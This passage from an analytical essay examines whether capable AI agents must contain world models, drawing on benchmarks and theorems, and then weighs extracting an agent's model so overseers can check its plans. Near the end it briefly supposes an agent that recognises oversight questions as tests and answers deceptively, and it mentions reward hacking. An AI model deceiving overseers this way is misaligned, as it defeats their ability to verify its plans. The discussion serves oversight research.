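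The last premise, a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to depth n, is the hardest to meet, because complete failure on a single goal violates it. A goal with 50 runs of the test suite is also far too long for any model to read when written in the theorem's formal language. An observer could put it in English ("at most 15 of the next 50 runs pass"), but the agent would then have to keep an accurate count through a long transcript. The failure rate is also relative to the best possible agent, and nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do outside small artificial environments. There appears to be no published estimate of δ for a language-model agent at any depth. Theorems about average competence, or about one transition at a time, require less, but researchers would still have to measure the agent on the relevant goals.

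### Where the agent ends

The theorem concerns the policy of the whole system, including its notes and tools. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes that current systems often contain parts of a world model, but these parts are spread across prompts, the network's weights, searchable databases, tools and the code that controls the agent.

Suppose the coding agent's notes record that the tests passed in 31 of the last 100 runs. The agent can then choose well between either-or goals by reading the note, so the network's weights don't need to represent p. If someone deletes the note, the policy changes. A proof that the system encodes p therefore wouldn't show that the language model does, and a researcher who probed the network might not find p there.

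Some designers add a separate predictor. In the web agents of *RLVR-World* (2025), one model proposes several actions, a second predicts the result of each, and a third scores the predictions. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that most such predictors forecast the effects of actions but leave the agent to work out the hidden state, and it proposes a separate module that does both.

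When a coding agent can use a predictor of this kind, whether the agent "contains" a model of the tests depends on whether the predictor counts as part of the agent, which the theorem doesn't specify. Suppose the agent can call a simulator of the test suite. If the simulator is part of the agent, the agent's policy encodes whatever the simulator encodes. If it is part of the environment, each call is an action with an observed result, so the agent is practising and its policy need not encode p.

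### Why task horizons don't measure n or δ

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a figure that can look like a goal depth. Its 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR described its June figures as not robust, and it doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

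Human working time is a poor guide to the number of sub-goals. Running a test suite 1,000 times and counting the passes is a goal of depth 2,001 in the main proof, but a programmer could write a script for it in a few minutes. Fixing one obscure bug might take them two days but involve only one sub-goal, "Eventually have the bug fixed".

A success rate of 50% also isn't a failure rate of 0.5, unless the best possible agent would always succeed.

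METR's figure also summarises success over a sample of tasks, whereas the theorem's δ limits the failure rate on every goal. Suppose one agent completes each four-hour task half the time, and another always completes half of these tasks and never completes the rest. Both have a four-hour horizon. If the best possible agent would complete all the tasks, the first agent's failure rate is 0.5 on each task, and the second's worst failure rate is 1. Cifuentes's guarantee for randomising agents disappears at 0.5, so neither rate would be low enough.

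A long horizon suggests that an agent knows something about how its tools behave, because it would otherwise struggle to finish long tasks. But we can't use the horizon to calculate how accurate that knowledge is.

### Affordances and partial world models

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent is competent at most goals rather than all of them. They all did the work at Google DeepMind, and Richens is a co-author.

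The agents choose between abstract actions, which are ready-made routines such as "pick up the orange block and place it at this point". An intent describes what should happen when the agent carries out an abstract action. For each starting state, it gives a probability distribution over the sequences of states and actions that should follow. The agent satisfies an intent to degree ζ (zeta) if the intended and true distributions differ by at most ζ under a chosen distance measure.

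An affordance is a set of pairs, each a state and an abstract action, for which the agent satisfies the intent to degree ζ. If a robot's hand is next to a block, "pick up the block" leaves the block in its gripper, so that pair belongs to the affordance. If the hand is across the room, the same routine grasps nothing. An affordance is robust if, for tasks drawn at random from some distribution, the probability that the agent fails to satisfy the intent to that degree is at most a small number v. (The paper writes δ for v and n for m.) Picking up an uncovered block is likely to be robust, since success depends on the robot's body and not on whether the task is to build a tower or clear the table.

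To connect this with competence, Khetarpal and colleagues measure distance by how far the agent's chance of completing a task falls short of the best possible agent's. It is a difference between two probabilities, whereas Richens and colleagues' δ is a fraction. The agent's shortfall must be at most ζ on all but a proportion v of tasks up to a given depth. The tasks use the same kinds of sub-goals as before, with abstract actions in place of single steps.

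Let p be the probability that an afforded abstract action leads from s to s'. If the agent is deterministic and every state is reachable from every other, their Theorem 1 states that, for any ε above zero,

P(|estimate − p| ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(mε)/(1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(m(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(v(1 − v)). The proof requires v to be below one half.

The proof uses the original either-or goals. If the agent stays within its limit and starts with a, then P(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − ζ)/2. If it starts with b, the same lower bound applies to the probability of the other branch. Chebyshev's inequality then puts the switching point within √((1 + ζ)/(1 − ζ)) standard deviations of mp, which gives φ.

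However, the agent may now exceed its limit on a few goals, so one switch from b to a could be a mistake. The observer therefore picks the switching point that disagrees with the fewest of the agent's choices across all thresholds. This point can land Δ places outside the permitted range only if wrong choices are at least as common as right ones over a run of Δ or more thresholds. For a run of length l, the probability of this is at most ρ^l. Summing these bounds over all lengths from Δ upwards gives ρ^Δ/(1 − ρ), and setting Δ = mε gives the theorem. This argument covers errors in only one direction, so the published bound seems to need doubling to cover both.

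With ζ = 0.1, v = 0.05 and 100 attempts, φ is 0.055 and ρ is 0.44. The probability that the estimate is wrong by more than 0.105 is at most 2.8%, or 5.6% after doubling. With 1,000 attempts, the same limits apply to an error of more than 0.022. The bound weakens quickly as v grows. If v is 0.2, the formula gives a probability above 1 for an error of more than 0.105 with 100 attempts, so the bound provides no information.

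The bound also assumes that whether the agent exceeds its limit on one task is independent of how it does on any other. This seems unrealistic, because an agent with a false belief about a transition will make the same mistake repeatedly. If p is 0.3 but the agent acts as if it were 0.5, then with 100 attempts it badly misjudges nearly twenty thresholds in a row. If it is wrong in this way about one transition in twenty and otherwise chooses perfectly, it exceeds its limit on only about 1% of the goals. For ζ = 0.1 and v = 0.05, the theorem would imply that the probability of an error as large as 0.2 is below 1 in 40,000, yet one transition in twenty has such an error. Nayebi's theorem about average failure rates is weaker, but it doesn't need this assumption.

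The proof applies to any agent that accepts the tasks, whether or not a language model chooses its actions. The claim covers only the actions the agent can use reliably, which suits a general-purpose agent better than a claim about its whole environment.

### The tabletop experiments

Khetarpal and colleagues' second theorem concerns the use of partial models in planning. Suppose only one sequence of six actions completes a task, and an agent searches by trying sequences at random. With 20 possible actions at each step, it needs 64 million tries on average. If a partial model narrows the choice to 5 actions, it needs 15,625. The partial model might leave out an action that the task requires, so they design a method that sometimes tries the actions it excludes. For sequences of length L, this method needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many tries as the best fixed mixture of the two approaches.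 That factor is about 41 here, so if the partial model includes every required action, the method needs at most about 640,000 tries on average, a hundredth of the 64 million.

The experiment tested the idea in a simulation where a robot arm had to move blocks close together on a table. A language model predicted the result of each action, and the robot searched through these predictions for a good plan. In one condition, the search could consider any action. In another, it was limited to actions that the language model predicted were possible, based on written rules such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. In the third, it was limited to the actions that really were possible. The search could run up to four simulated attempts, and the results are averages over four runs.

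| Three blocks | Any action | Actions listed by the language model | Correct list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score | 0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| Simulated attempts needed | more than 4 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Calls to the language model | 40 | 43.25 | 15.75 |
| Steps to complete the task | more than 10 | 5 | 2 |

With five blocks, the robot that used the language model's list earned an average reward of 1.56, compared with 0.79 when it considered every action. With seven blocks, the rewards were 0.21 and −0.84. Using the list didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, because generating the list also required calls.

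These results show that a rough guide to what is possible can improve search. They don't test Theorem 1, because the researchers prompted the language model for predictions directly and didn't recover probabilities from an agent's choices. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, errors in the list of possible actions made the search fail badly, so an agent can plan poorly even when its predictions are right.

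### How well language models predict the results of actions

One can also test a language model's knowledge by asking it what an action will do. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues did this in five text environments. They gave each model the history so far and the next action, then checked whether it predicted the environment's response exactly. They also measured how often the same models completed tasks in four of the environments. The table gives results for four of their seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models saw three examples before predicting.

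| Model | Household: correct predictions | Household: tasks completed | Science: correct predictions | Science: tasks completed | Shopping: correct predictions | Shopping: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 8% | 56% | 13% | 62% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 67% | 52% | 43% | 64% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 91% | 49% | 68% | 66% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 82% | 73% | 66% | 57% | 61% |

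Better prediction was only weakly associated with better task success. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.54 for the household tasks, 0.21 for science and 0.14 for shopping. With so few models, any of these correlations could be due to chance. In the text-game environment, every model completed at least 97% of tasks, so success there varied too little to show a relationship with prediction.

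The theorem implies that knowledge is necessary for competence, not that it is sufficient, so GPT-4o mini's results are consistent with it. In the science environment, GPT-5 completed more than two thirds of tasks but predicted fewer than half of the responses. This seems harder to reconcile with the theorem, but the prediction score may understate what GPT-5 knew. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly, so a model could know what would happen and phrase it differently. In the household environment, GPT-5's score rose from 35% without examples to 67% with three, and learning the expected wording probably contributed as much to this as learning about households.

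Predicting the output of software tools was much harder. Without special training, no model predicted any response exactly. Some of this difficulty comes from missing information, since a model can know what a weather service does without knowing today's temperature in Oslo. When Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of tool use, it predicted 49% of responses exactly. It got 99.9% right when trained on household tasks and 98.6% when trained on science tasks.

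They also had agents act inside these trained models, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions chosen in the real environment for household tasks, but only 67% as often for shopping. GPT-5, for example, completed 51% of shopping tasks in the real environment, but 31% when it had chosen its actions inside the trained model. Searches in a shop return a wide variety of results, which are harder to predict than the contents of a kitchen.

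Results for code are similar. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a language model to predict the output of machine-learning programs before they run. The model's predictions agreed with the actual output 59.4% of the time, and 62.8% when it also had to predict details such as the type of error separately.

A better test of whether prediction improves performance is to change only the predictor. *RLVR-World* does this on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. It keeps the same models for proposing and scoring actions, and compares a predictor trained only on examples with one trained further by reinforcement learning. It reports significant improvements with the second predictor. This supports the claim that better predictions help such an agent, but this agent is designed to depend on predictions, so the result doesn't show that every successful web agent must make them.

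The data that agents usually learn from may not teach them a full transition model either. The theorem's world model covers every action available at each point, including ones a competent person would never take. According to *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, typical records show only the action someone took, not what the alternatives would have done. The researchers therefore collected the results of several actions from the same page.

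### Good routes from a bad map

Other experiments have found models that perform impressively even though their outputs imply an incorrect map or law. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions between the 4,580 intersections of Manhattan. Each network received a starting point and a destination, then predicted the turns one at a time. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random routes.

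The researchers tested whether each network had a consistent map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they reach different intersections, it should identify the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The researchers also tested the effect of detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

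| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same continuations after routes to the same place | 10% | 50% |
| Recognises continuations that separate two places | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
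| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 97% |

The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys but performed very poorly when it had to take detours. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the second network's routes, they had to include streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

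This doesn't contradict the theorem. The first network accepted only one kind of goal, a destination, and chose its own route there. The theorem requires competence at goals that would also send it off that route, such as "Eventually be at this corner and turn north, then Eventually be at the destination". The detours tested something similar, and the network failed. Because streets have fixed directions, the environment is deterministic, and goals of depth 3 would be enough to expose a false street. The network trained on random routes had more varied experience, handled detours better and had a more consistent map, as one would expect if wider competence requires a better model.

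Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose language models, although the models they tested are now old. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated them as equivalent only 21% of the time.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report an even wider gap. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For a comparison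 system that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

The orbit network is not an agent, since it takes no actions. But even if it were, a world model in the theorem's sense only has to predict accurately what comes next, and by that standard the network has a very good model of orbits. Vafa and colleagues instead require a network to use the underlying state when it learns a new task from a few examples. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that investigates why the network failed to learn gravity, also distinguishes predicting what happens next from capturing the mechanism that explains it. The theorem does not imply that an agent has captured the mechanism.

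Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on a line of up to five positions and on the board game Othello. To see what state a network relied on, they gave it many small new tasks whose answers depended only on the true state, meaning the position or the board. They checked whether it treated situations with the same state alike, and whether it treated situations with different states differently. On the line with five positions, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) made only legal moves but scored 0.48 and 0.68 on these two checks, respectively, where 1 is perfect.

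When networks trained on Othello had to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong, but the boards they produced still allowed the right set of legal moves. They had learned as much of the board as their training task required. This fits Nayebi's point about distinctions that make no difference to an agent's goals.

These cases do show that it is risky to infer a world model from impressive performance. The routes and orbits were nearly perfect even though the map and the law were wrong, and only unfamiliar tasks revealed the errors. A language-model agent may likewise do very well on the tasks people usually give it but lack the broad competence that the theorem requires.

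### What one can conclude

The theorem gives no reason to build a separate simulator for a language-model agent, because a policy that met its conditions would already encode the environment's transition probabilities. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate agents' environments, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and argues that research on language-model agents has neglected world models in favour of policies. If adding a simulator improves an agent, that is probably because the agent's policy falls short of the theorem's conditions or because the agent makes poor use of what it knows.

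The theorem and its extensions support a conditional claim. If the coding agent randomised its choices but had a failure rate of at most 0.25 on the either-or goals for its test suite, with 100 runs per goal, its choices would reveal the true pass rate of 0.3 to within about 0.07. If its choices implied a pass rate of 0.5 instead, its failure rate on at least one of those goals would exceed 0.25. Similar claims hold for every action the agent can repeat. Nobody appears to have shown that a current language-model agent meets the condition, even for one test suite, so the theorem doesn't yet establish that any of them contains a world model.

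## What follows for building and overseeing agents?

Richens and colleagues draw three practical conclusions from their theorem: developers of general agents can't avoid learning a world model, no agent can be reliably general in an environment where a world model can't be learned, and overseers could extract an agent's model to check its plans. The first two hold in a narrower sense than their wording suggests. The third would require asking the agent a very large number of questions.

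### "No model-free path"

A developer could still use a model-free method to train an agent that meets the theorem's conditions, even though Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". "Model-free" describes how an agent trains, while the theorem concerns what the finished policy encodes. The theorem implies only that such an agent would end up encoding the transition probabilities, much as the model-free agents in the Reacher task learned Q-values that implied an accurate model.

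Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem removes a major reason for preferring model-free training, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model. If developers face this difficulty anyway, they can tackle it directly with an explicit model, which may also make the agent quicker to train, better at planning and easier to interpret. But the same premise also supports model-free training, because if broad training produces a model anyway, developers have less need to build one. The theorem doesn't compare the resources the two approaches require, so developers need other evidence to choose between them.

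### When a separate model helps

The best evidence for explicit models is that they help agents make better use of data. According to the survey *World Models*, model-free methods need tens of millions of interactions, whereas a learned predictor can turn each real transition into many simulated ones. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from recorded data alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent practised inside a learned model of the game, which got most of its knowledge from videos with no record of the player's actions. An agent that learned only by copying players' actions couldn't have used those videos directly.

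An explicit model also makes an agent's knowledge available for new goals. In the Reacher task, the model was implicit, so researchers had to extract it and train a new policy inside it before anyone could use what the agent had learned about joint velocities.

However, Letcher and colleagues point to delayed Q-learning, a model-free method whose guaranteed data needs are comparable to those of model-based methods. Having a model therefore does not inherently reduce the data an agent needs. Zhu argues that a single system can learn both to predict and to act, so developers need not choose between a separate model and none. An explicit model that tries to cover every action can make planning worse, as it did in the block-moving experiments by Khetarpal and colleagues.

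A separate module may not be a world model in the theorem's sense. Some systems that plan with a learned model, such as the game-playing program MuZero, need that model to predict values correctly but not states. Different transition probabilities can give the same values, so such a module may be good enough for the agent's task even if it misrepresents the environment.

The benefit for oversight also depends on how the agent uses its model. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit models, which people can query directly, from implicit ones, which have no separate function to query. Even when the model is explicit, an agent has to consult it only if it searches through the model before acting. Many agents use an explicit model only during training, to generate practice data or improve the policy, so inspecting the model shows an overseer what the policy practised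 on but not necessarily what drives its choices.

The theorem may be more useful for choosing training tasks than a design. Richens and colleagues suggest looking for small sets of simple tasks that an agent can master only by learning its whole environment. Lu and colleagues would concentrate training on bottlenecks, the transitions that many successful plans pass through. Either approach could fail if the agent memorized answers to the training tasks, since it would then do no better on other tasks.

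### Where nobody can learn the dynamics

Richens and colleagues infer that training a broadly capable agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Suppose a repair works half the time, but a robot has seen only 25 attempts. Its estimate of the success rate will typically be off by about 0.1. If the robot acts as though the repair works 60% of the time, Theorem 1 implies that it will fail at a rate of at least 0.75 on some either-or goal with 100 attempts. Using exact binomial probabilities raises this figure to 0.97.

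Randomness alone does not prevent an agent from learning a model, although Richens and colleagues list unpredictability among the obstacles. An agent can learn the odds of a fair coin without being able to predict each toss, and if it bets as well as possible, its failure rate is zero. The harder cases are transitions that are rarely observed, too numerous to learn or liable to change.

The limit also doesn't apply to every long goal. If the robot can keep trying, it will eventually complete the repair whatever the odds. The theorem rules out a low failure rate on all composite goals at once, including those that depend on the exact odds. An agent could be useful for years in an environment that nobody can model accurately, provided its work rarely depends on the exact odds.

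Agents that learn as they act can avoid this limit if they have time to practise, and sharing results saves time. Reducing the robot's typical error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 2,500 attempts. At one attempt per hour, one robot would need more than three months, but a hundred robots sharing their results would need about a day. Sharing doesn't help with an event that happens once, or with odds that change faster than the robots can learn them. Richens and colleagues hope that researchers will derive formal limits on agents' capabilities from what agents can learn. Such limits would have to cover learning during the task as well as before it to apply to these robots.

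### Checking plans with an extracted model

Overseers can't easily judge an agent's plans if the agent understands its environment better than they do. Richens and colleagues note that AI systems already solve prediction problems in fields that people can't model. They see extracting the agent's model of its environment as a possible solution, because the theorem guarantees a more accurate model as agents get better at long goals. They also expect reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its developers intended, to become a serious concern for such agents.

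They connect this idea with several safety proposals. One is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It requires an accurate predictive model of the agent and its environment, so that overseers can verify a plan before the agent carries it out. An extracted model could supply the part about the environment. The overseer would give the agent a simulated state, note the action it chose, draw the next state from the recovered probabilities and repeat. Thousands of runs would show how often the plan led to harm. The overseer would have to specify which outcomes were harmful, since transition probabilities don't include that.

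The extracted model may assign zero probability to rare accidents, so a plan that takes a small risk hundreds of times could look safe.

Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025 to avoid the dangers of agents. Richens and colleagues class it with passive oracles, systems that answer questions about the world but don't act in it. Extraction could turn an agent's knowledge into something like an oracle, but somebody would first have to build the capable agent that the proposal is meant to avoid. Extraction is therefore more relevant to agents that already exist.

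In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to supervise an agent that knows more than its supervisor. Extraction has some appeal here because the overseer infers what the agent knows from its choices rather than its explanations. But the agent still makes these choices in response to the overseer's questions, and it may not answer them competently.

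### How many questions it takes

With 100 attempts per goal, a binary search takes at most seven questions for each transition. The 20-state environment has 2,000 transitions, so the total is about 14,000 questions, which a computer could get through quickly.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them. Thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether each of thirty valves is open, give about 10⁹ states and 10¹⁸ pairs of states. With five actions and seven questions per transition, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁹ questions. Asking them at a million per second would take 1.3 million years.

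An overseer who already knew something about the environment could ask far fewer:

| What the overseer knows about the 30 features | Questions needed | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 million years |
| The five possible outcomes of each action in each state | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 days |
| Which three features affect each feature's next value | 8,400 | under a second |

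The last row assumes that, given the present state and the action, the features change independently. Each feature then has only eight relevant situations for each action, which makes 30 × 8 × 5 = 1,200 probabilities. The goals would refer to any state with the right values of the three features, instead of one exact state. So extraction could be practical in large environments, but only if the overseer already knew much of their structure, and overseers know the least about structure in unfamiliar environments, where they most need help.

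### Extracting a model more efficiently

P-learning, the method in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, fits a single model to all the agent's Q-values together instead of measuring transitions one at a time. In tests on FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when moves had fixed results, from four goals when wind made the moves uncertain, and from 20 when the agent could teleport at random.

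Recovering the model provably does not require more goals as the number of states grows. If each action has at most N possible outcomes, 2N − 1 goals with generic rewards are enough, or N − 1 if the observer knows which outcomes are possible. For five outcomes, that is nine goals, or four with this knowledge. This result assumes exact Q-values, and small errors in them can cause larger errors in the model.

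P-learning is promising, but it needs Q-values, so it can't be used when overseers can observe only an agent's choices. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested it on very large finite environments, and their theory doesn't cover agents that see only part of the world. Their Reacher results also suggest a reason for overseers to extract models even when an agent seems limited. Overseers who test an agent only on its training goals may underestimate what somebody could do with the knowledge it contains.

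Another way to save effort is to recover only part of the model. Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem covers the actions an agent can use reliably, and Lu and colleagues propose certifying particular transitions in a trusted test environment. They call this a "scoped audit", which supports no claim about anything outside the certified set. A partial model could help a developer decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is less useful for preventing accidents, which may well involve actions the agent hasn't mastered.

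### Whether the agent answers competently

The error bound applies only if the agent is competent on the overseer's questions, and skill at its ordinary work doesn't guarantee that. The agent might recognise a question as a test and answer as if a dangerous action were safe. If its answers were all consistent with the same false model, the overseer couldn't detect the problem by comparing them.

The overseer could test the agent's competence by letting it carry out its choices. The better branch of an either-or goal has at least an even chance of success, so an agent that succeeds much less than half the time over many such goals must be choosing or acting badly, whatever the true probabilities are.

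But each of these trials involves up to 100 attempts at the transition, and an overseer who watched them could estimate the probability by counting successes. Extraction is most valuable for actions that are too dangerous, slow or expensive to try, and this test can't be run on those actions. The overseer would have to assume that an agent that answers well about safe actions also answers well about dangerous ones, and the theorem doesn't support that assumption.

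### Whether people can interpret the states

Algorithm 1 also requires a list of states, because the overseer has to name states in the goals. The 20-state environment came with such a list, but a robot's camera images don't. Even at 64 by 64 pixels in black and white, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible images, and nobody could check a plan using the probability that one exact image follows another.

An overseer would instead use broader descriptions, such as "the pump is off". Suppose a restart works 95% of the time if the pump is intact and 20% of the time if it has a hidden crack, which the agent can hear but the overseer can't. If the overseer asks about a cracked pump, a competent agent will choose as if the restart had a 20% chance of working. This is a useful warning, but the overseer still won't know about the crack. The answer for the next pump might be 95%, and a model with only one probability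 for "pump off" would be wrong about at least one of the two pumps.

Researchers who look for world models inside networks face a similar difficulty, since they must either assume a set of states or find one in the network's activity. Building an explicit model doesn't necessarily avoid this. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, such models may describe states with explicit variables or with learned representations. An overseer can query a model that uses learned representations as often as they like and still not understand its predictions.
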